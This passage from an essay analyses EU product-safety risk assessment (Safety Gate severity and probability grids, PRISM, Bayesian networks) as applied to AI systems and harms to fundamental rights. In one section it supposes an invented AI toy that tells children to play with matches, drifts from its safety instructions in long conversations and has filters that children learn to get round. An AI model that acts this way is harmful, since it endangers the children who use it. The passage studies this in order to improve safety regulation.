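| 3 | Significant negative effect, reversible only with significant effort by specialists | A toy leaks a family's data, and a lawyer needs months to undo the identity theft |
| 2 | Negative effect, reversible within a certain period with specialist help | A faulty credit score stands until an ombudsman corrects it |
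| 1 | Negative effect, usually completely reversible in the short term without specialists | An app wrongly locks a user out for a day |

Reversibility is a sensible test for many violations of rights, since people can change a leaked password but not a leaked fingerprint. However, the column has no place for small, permanent harms. If a voice assistant tells a stranger someone's birthday, levels 1 and 2 do not fit because nobody can make the stranger forget it, and the effect is too slight for levels 3 and 4. The column can also underrate large harms that end quickly. If faulty software cuts off a family's benefits and an official restores them three weeks later, the harm seems to fit level 2, although the family may have gone hungry in the meantime.

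The column applies only to products under the 2019 market surveillance law, and only to interests that Union harmonisation legislation protects. A product outside that law, such as a hammer, would get no rating for harm to privacy, but an AI system might, because the AI Act brings all the systems it covers under the 2019 law.

It is unsettled whether the column covers fundamental rights. The Commission lists the environment, animals, energy resources, property, public security and economic transactions as examples of protected interests, but not rights. The words "such as" before the list allow for other interests, and the Parliament and Council describe the AI Act as protecting "public interests as regards health safety and fundamental rights". If rights are a public interest and the AI Act is harmonisation legislation, rights belong in the column.

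Two features of Article 79 count against the first reading. It mentions fundamental rights separately, which would be unnecessary if the 2019 definition obviously included them. It also has its own system for informing other countries, so a rights violation can become known across the EU without Safety Gate. The first reading still seems stronger, because the Commission tied the column to whatever interests the harmonisation laws protect and left the list open. However, an authority that issued a serious-risk alert purely for discrimination should expect the company to challenge it.

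The new ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes, would make a better first case. The ban protects dignity and private life, but the Parliament and Council also justify it by the lasting psychological harm to victims. An assessor could therefore rank the harm in both columns without first having to win the argument about rights. The victim usually isn't the app's user, but the method covers bystanders, and the Commission expects assessors to consider harms that do not injure end users.

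Harms from hiring software are harder to rank for now, because assessors are supposed to judge harms to other interests in light of the requirements that protect them, and the AI Act's main requirements for this software apply only from December 2027. Before then, the authorities responsible for AI could agree on examples for each severity level. The Commission gives such work to administrative cooperation groups, in which national authorities for one sector meet.

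### Whether anyone can measure a violation of rights

According to Gasiola and colleagues, some legal scholars object that it is contradictory to measure the value of a fundamental right at all. The Commission stated in its impact assessment for the AI Act that it could not quantify the effects on fundamental rights, at least not in money.

Gasiola and colleagues accept much of this. A loss of privacy often leaves no visible trace. The same interference can matter much more to one person than to another, and an AI system's effects can spread to millions of people in ways nobody can follow. These harms also have no natural unit of measurement, since euros work for damaged property but make little sense for free speech or democracy.

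They reply that an assessor only has to put harms in order and doesn't need a unit to measure them. Courts already do this with rights. When a court decides that data protection outweighs a company's freedom to do business in a particular case, it ranks the two, and over many cases an observer can work out which interferences courts consider worse. Courts sometimes even put a sum on a violation, as when an EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred outside the EU. Legislators also made a kind of ranking when they listed high-risk uses in the AI Act.

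This reply works well for the severity column, where the assessor only has to choose one of four ranks, but less well for the grid. Each severity level there counts for as much as a tenfold rise in probability, so an assessor who moves a harm up one level in effect treats it as ten times as bad. A ranking alone cannot justify that number. Court decisions may not even give a consistent ranking, because whether a right prevails can vary from case to case.

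The health column also rests on a convention, since nobody has measured that a severed finger is ten times as bad as a broken one. Assessors have used that convention for years and illustrated it with long tables of injuries. Rights have no such tables yet, which makes ratings of harm to rights less predictable. That is a reason to write the tables, but it doesn't prove that these harms can't be ranked.

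### Putting severity first

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act puts severity first. A regulator ranks the harm by severity and estimates its probability only if it is severe enough. The alternative is to multiply severity by probability for each possible harm and add up the results, which gives the expected risk. Gasiola and colleagues point out that this can make an extreme harm look minor if it is unlikely enough.

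Gasiola and colleagues' best evidence is the ban on police use of live facial recognition in public places. The ban has exceptions for certain purposes, but it does not depend on how likely the system is to harm anyone. Similarly, legislators chose uses with severe potential effects for the high-risk list, and a company can then argue that its own system poses no significant risk. The evidence is weaker for some of the other bans, including the one on exploiting vulnerabilities, where the likelihood of harm is part of the definition. Gasiola and colleagues treat likelihood there as a second step.

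The Safety Gate grid combines severity with probability, so a level 4 harm with a probability of one in two million is a low risk, the same as a scratch that happens to one user in 500. The presumption for probable level 3 and 4 harms comes closer to putting severity first. An authority might well prefer to use it for violations of rights, where probabilities are often guesswork.

Severity-first assessment can screen out harms that are small each time. Gasiola and colleagues mention social media posts that each affect a user's mental health slightly. None of these posts would pass a severity threshold if ranked one by one. An assessor can avoid this by ranking their combined effect. After a year of such posts, a user may have depression, which is a level 2 harm or worse.

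## Whether the probability of AI harm can be estimated

The European Commission notes in the 2019 guidelines that assessors can usually predict the severity of an injury with more certainty than its probability. Even for simple products, the probability depends on how people behave. For an AI product, it also depends on how the product behaves, which can change after the sale.

### How well assessors estimate ordinary risks

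In 2021, ten market surveillance authorities from seven EU countries and Iceland worked through difficult cases together. They chose four groups of hazards as the hardest to assess: fire and explosion, radiation, chemicals, and novel products. For novel products, they studied connected devices and drones. The European Commission's final report on the project, *Risk assessment and management*, lists missing data, missing test reports and a lack of expertise as recurring problems. It also refers to the "subjective nature of determining the injury scenario and the probabilities". The project ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is evidence about novelty in general.

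British figures also suggest that assessors sometimes cannot reach a conclusion. According to the Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Product Safety Database report 2025 to 2026*, 1,322 notifications recorded the outcome of an assessment, and 144 of those outcomes (11%) were "inconclusive". Another 1,074 notifications gave no risk level, but giving one was not mandatory.

The European Commission expected estimation to become easier as worked examples accumulated. However, the Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Product Safety Risk Assessment Methodology (PRISM) resources* (2024) warn against transferring the probabilities in their six fictitious assessments to other products.

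### Seven objections and a Bayesian alternative

Hunte, Neil and Fenton (2021), in *A causal Bayesian network approach for consumer product safety and risk assessment*, list seven limitations of the EU method, which they call RAPEX. Several look different next to the text of the 2019 guidelines:

| Limitation, according to Hunte and colleagues | What the 2019 guidelines contain |
|---|---|
| Limited handling of uncertainty | Assessors try a lower and a higher value for each input, but each calculation uses single figures |
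| Unusable with little or no historical data | Assessors can use data on similar products, and a group of three to five experts for a new kind of product |
| No causal explanation of the data | A warning that few reported accidents do not imply a low risk, but no way to correct the figures |
| No distinction between types of users | Separate scenarios for very vulnerable, vulnerable and other consumers |
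| No account of product combinations and how users interact with them | No general rule, though the socket protector example depends on a plug pulling the protector off |
| No account of the user's exposure to the hazard | An instruction to consider how often and how long people use the product, but no formula |
| Unusable when the hazard or the usage is unknown | Lists of typical hazards, which help only with known ones |

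The objection about types of users is largely wrong, although the guidelines don't calculate how much risk each group would accept in return for the product's benefits. The objection about exposure misdescribes the instructions, but it is a fair criticism of how they are applied, since the folding chair example seems to count a single unfolding. The first and third objections are the strongest. The last objection is true but applies to any method, because nobody can assign a probability to a hazard they haven't thought of.

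Hunte and colleagues propose a Bayesian network instead. This is a diagram of causes and effects in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes. When evidence comes in, software updates the other probabilities using Bayes' theorem. In their simplest example, 30% of products have a defect, inspectors test 80% of the defective ones, and a test catches the defect 80% of the time. A defective product therefore has a 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36 chance of passing unnoticed. If nobody has found a defect in a product, the chance that it has one is:

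0.3 × 0.36 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.36) ≈ 0.13

The probability falls from 30% to 13%. It doesn't fall to zero, because perhaps nobody tested the product or the test missed the defect.

*Product risk assessment* (Hunte, Neil and Fenton, 2020) describes the full network in more detail. The network also includes the maker's record, the number of uses, and protections such as smoke alarms or watchful parents. It can also adjust for unrealistic tests. One failure in 2,000 test uses gives a rate of about 0.001 per use if the tests were typical of normal use. If the testing was poor, the network raises the estimate for normal use to 0.02.

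Hunte and colleagues compared the network with RAPEX on a teddy bear whose eye can come off and injure a small child. With 4,000 uses and no parent stepping in, the network estimated a 0.07 probability of a major injury and rated the risk "very high", while RAPEX rated it "serious". With 200 uses and an 80% chance that a parent steps in, the network estimated about 35 major injuries among 20,000 bears and rated the risk low to very low, while RAPEX still rated it "serious".

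This is a weak test of RAPEX because the RAPEX ratings used the network's own probabilities, so it compares only the last step, in which a probability becomes a risk level. The disagreement more likely comes from the two methods' different thresholds than from the network's counting minor injuries as well, which is Hunte and colleagues' explanation. Counting more injuries can't make a product appear safer. Neil and Fenton are directors of Agena, the company that makes the software and helped fund the research.

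The other case is a new kettle with no test data, so the modellers borrowed data from three similar kettles. The network put the probability of a major injury at 0.005 if the maker had a poor record and nobody had reported an injury, but at 0.00004 if the maker had an excellent record and there had been one major injury. One injury among 50,000 to 100,000 kettles is a low rate, provided that people report every injury. But the modellers apparently entered the one report as a complete count without entering the absence of reports as a count of zero, which accounts for much of the gap.

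Shi (2025), in *Application of Bayesian Networks in Consumer Product Safety and Risk Assessment*, also recommends Bayesian networks as an improvement on the RAPEX grid. They combine scattered evidence and show uncertainty better than the grid does. But the kettle estimate depends on having data from similar kettles. For a toy with a new language model, someone has to decide which older products are similar enough, and the estimate may depend heavily on that choice.

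### Which event to count

Gasiola and colleagues point out that "the probability of harm" can mean the chance that one interaction with an AI system causes harm, or the chance that at least one interaction does so during a year. The second figure can be far higher because it covers all users' interactions over the whole year.

Take an invented AI toy. It gives a dangerous reply, such as telling a child to play with matches, once in 100,000 exchanges. A child has 20 exchanges a day with it for two years, or 14,600 in total. If the exchanges are independent, the chance of at least one dangerous reply is:

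1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^14,600 ≈ 0.136

Suppose a child who hears such a reply acts on it 1 time in 50, and that acting on it leads to a grave injury 1 time in 10.

0.136 × 1/50 × 1/10 ≈ 1/3,700

On the EU grid, this is a high risk at severity 3 and a serious risk at severity 4. If the assessor counted one exchange instead, the result would be 1/50,000,000, a low risk at any severity. Other choices give other ratings for the same toy:

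| Event counted | Probability | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One exchange harms the child | 1/50,000,000 | Low | Low |
| One toy harms a child in the two months before a software update | 1/42,000 | Medium | High |
| One toy harms a child in two years | 1/3,700 | High | Serious |
| At least one of 100,000 toys harms a child in two years | Almost 1 | Serious | Serious |

The grid uses the probability over one product's lifetime, regardless of how many are sold, so the method adds up risk over time but not across people. The right figure to use is therefore the two-year figure for one toy.

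This rule is harder to apply to a chatbot. A toy has an owner and eventually breaks, whereas a chatbot may be a single service with ten million users and a new model every few months. If the service is one product, it will almost certainly harm someone during its lifetime. If each version is a separate product, its lifetime is short and the probability of harm is low. The 2024 criteria don't settle what counts as one product here, but the closest equivalent to one hammer is probably one person's use of the service, across all versions, for as long as people typically keep using it.

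### Where the numbers would come from

The toy's rate of dangerous replies, 1/100,000 exchanges, is the easiest of its figures to test. An assessor needs roughly 300,000 exchanges without a dangerous reply to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1/100,000. A computer can run that many, whereas breaking 300,000 hammers to see how they fail would be impractical. After 10,000 clean exchanges, the assessor can rule out only rates above about 3/10,000. At that rate, a child would almost certainly hear a dangerous reply within two years, and the probability of injury would be about 1/500, a serious risk even at severity 3.

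The test conversations also have to resemble those of real children, who mumble, change the subject and repeat questions. Companies may have logs of real conversations that would help, though Gasiola and colleagues warn that searching very large logs is expensive. The 1/50 and 1/10 figures are much harder to obtain, since it would be unethical to give children dangerous advice to see how many follow it. An assessor would have to infer them from accidents or from studies of how children obey adults and toys.

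The assumption that exchanges are independent is also doubtful. Dangerous replies may come in runs, for instance when the toy stops following its safety instructions during a long conversation. If they come ten at a time and the child decides only once per run whether to act, the probability of injury falls to about 1/34,500. That is a medium risk at severity 3 and a high risk at severity 4.

#### Software updates

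Ordinary products change slowly as they wear out, but an AI toy can change overnight when its maker updates the language model, and earlier tests then no longer describe the toy. Suppose an update after one year raises the rate of dangerous replies to 1/10,000. The chance of hearing at least one over two years rises to 0.55, and the probability of injury rises to about 1/900, which is a serious risk at severity 3. An update can also make the toy safer. Anyone assessing a toy already on the market has to predict the maker's future updates or redo the assessment after each major one.

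#### Users who adapt

The European Commission's 2019 guidelines note that frequent use can make people either more careful or more reckless. A child with an AI toy may learn that its replies are unreliable, or may come to trust it like a friend. If growing trust raised the chance of acting on a dangerous reply from 1/50 to 1/10, the toy would be a serious risk at severity 3. Older children may also learn how to get around the toy's filters, so the rate of dangerous replies can rise even if the software stays the same.

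#### Failures that all units share

If 100,000 toys each have a 1/3,700 chance of injuring a child, the expected number of injuries is about 27. If the toys fail independently, the total will usually be between 17 and 37. But the toys may all use the same AI model, and there might be a 10% chance that a flaw in it injures about 270 children and a 90% chance that no children are injured. The grid gives both cases the same rating because the probability for each toy is the same.

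Hammers from a batch made with bad steel all have the same flaw, but they break one at a time over the years. A faulty update can reach every toy on the same day. A corrected update can also reach them all in a day, which is much faster than a recall.

### When one failure harms many people

The grid also ignores how many people a single event harms. Suppose a product has a 1/10,000,000 chance of causing a million deaths during its lifetime. That is a low risk on the grid. A product with a 1/500 chance of killing one person is a serious risk. Yet the expected number of deaths is:

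- Mass harm: 1/10,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 0.1
- Single death: 1/500 × 1 = 0.002

The product with the low rating has fifty times as many expected deaths. Gasiola and colleagues criticise expected risk for making rare disasters look minor, but here it would show the potential disaster. The grid does not, because a single death already gets the highest severity level.

A defender of the method can reply that the rating alone was never meant to decide how an authority responds. Under the 2019 guidelines, an authority can still act quickly on a low risk when very many people use the product. This reply works for a toy that sells in the millions, but a mass disaster may kill people who have never used the product. The duty to notify other countries also depends on the rating, so countries that need a warning may not get one if the rating is low.

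The omission matters little for most consumer goods, since a product such as a hammer can't cause mass deaths, but it matters for AI systems that could help someone build a biological weapon. Gasiola and colleagues give this as an example of a risk too rare to measure. An assessor has no past cases from which to tell a probability of 1/10,000,000 from one of 1/10,000, yet at severity 4 the first is a low risk and any probability above the second is a serious risk.

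### What other methods add

Britain's *Product Safety Risk Assessment Methodology (PRISM)* keeps the EU grid but adds a second table for the number of units in use. A low risk becomes high above one million units, and a high risk becomes serious above 500,000. The invented toy, at severity 3, would therefore become a serious risk if enough units were in use.

The table is less useful for mass harm because it accounts for the number of units but not the number of victims. If just over a million copies of the disastrous product were in use and failed independently, there would be almost a 10% chance of a million deaths, and PRISM would rate the risk as high, one level below serious. Assessors also record whether one incident could hurt several people. This yes-or-no answer doesn't change the risk level, but they consider it when judging whether the public would tolerate the risk.

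PRISM also requires assessors to rate uncertainty as low, medium or high, with reasons. High uncertainty is typical of novel products. Assessors can also calculate how much an input would have to change to alter the risk level. For the toy at severity 3, a probability 3.7 times as high would make the risk serious. Since the 1/50 could easily be wrong by that much, the result should be reported as "high risk, high uncertainty". This rating adds no evidence, but it lets other authorities know how little there is, and the possibility of a serious risk may justify precautionary action.

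Another approach is to give a system a higher severity score if it affects more people. Leslie, Burr, Aitken and colleagues proposed this in 2022 in a framework for assessing AI's effects on human rights, written for the Council of Europe, which has since issued its own methodology. This adjusts the grid's result in the right direction, but the assessor still has to guess the likelihood of harm and the number of people affected, and has to accept the framework's choice of how many points to add when more people are affected.

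Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for systems such as nuclear power plants. They trace the chains of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each link. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for Artificial Intelligence* (Wisakanto, Rogero, Casheekar et al., 2025) extends the method to AI. Assessors systematically examine an AI system's capabilities and other features, trace how each could lead to harm in society, and record their estimates and reasons. This makes it harder to overlook a possible disaster or hide a weak assumption. But nuclear engineers have failure records for pumps and valves, while no comparable records exist for most of the links between a language model and a catastrophe, so experts have to estimate those probabilities by judgement.

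### Assessors with a stake in the result

When a result depends this much on definitions, an assessor can often get the result they want by choosing the definitions. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". Their main concern is the AI Act, under which companies assess many of their own systems and have fewer duties if the risk is low. The invented toy's maker could truthfully state that a single exchange has only a 1/50,000,000 chance of injuring a child. It could also assess each software version separately, or assume that a parent is always in the room.

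If a company estimates the probability of a harm by dividing observed harms by observed uses, a harm it has never recorded gets a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this gives the company a reason to collect little data. By this calculation, the toy with 10,000 clean test exchanges is harmless, but a cautious assessor who uses the upper limit of 3/10,000 would find a serious risk from the same test.

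Safety Gate is less exposed to this problem because a public authority sets the rating. But the authority may depend on the company for conversation logs, test results and notice of planned updates. PRISM advises authorities to check a company's own risk assessment and challenge it where necessary. To do this, they need access to the data behind the assessment.

Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability. This would expose interpretations chosen to make the risk look small, since the probability of harm per exchange is much less reassuring beside the probability over two years. But the grid accepts only one number, so the authorities would have to agree on the unit, the period of use and the treatment of updates before they knew whom the result would favour.
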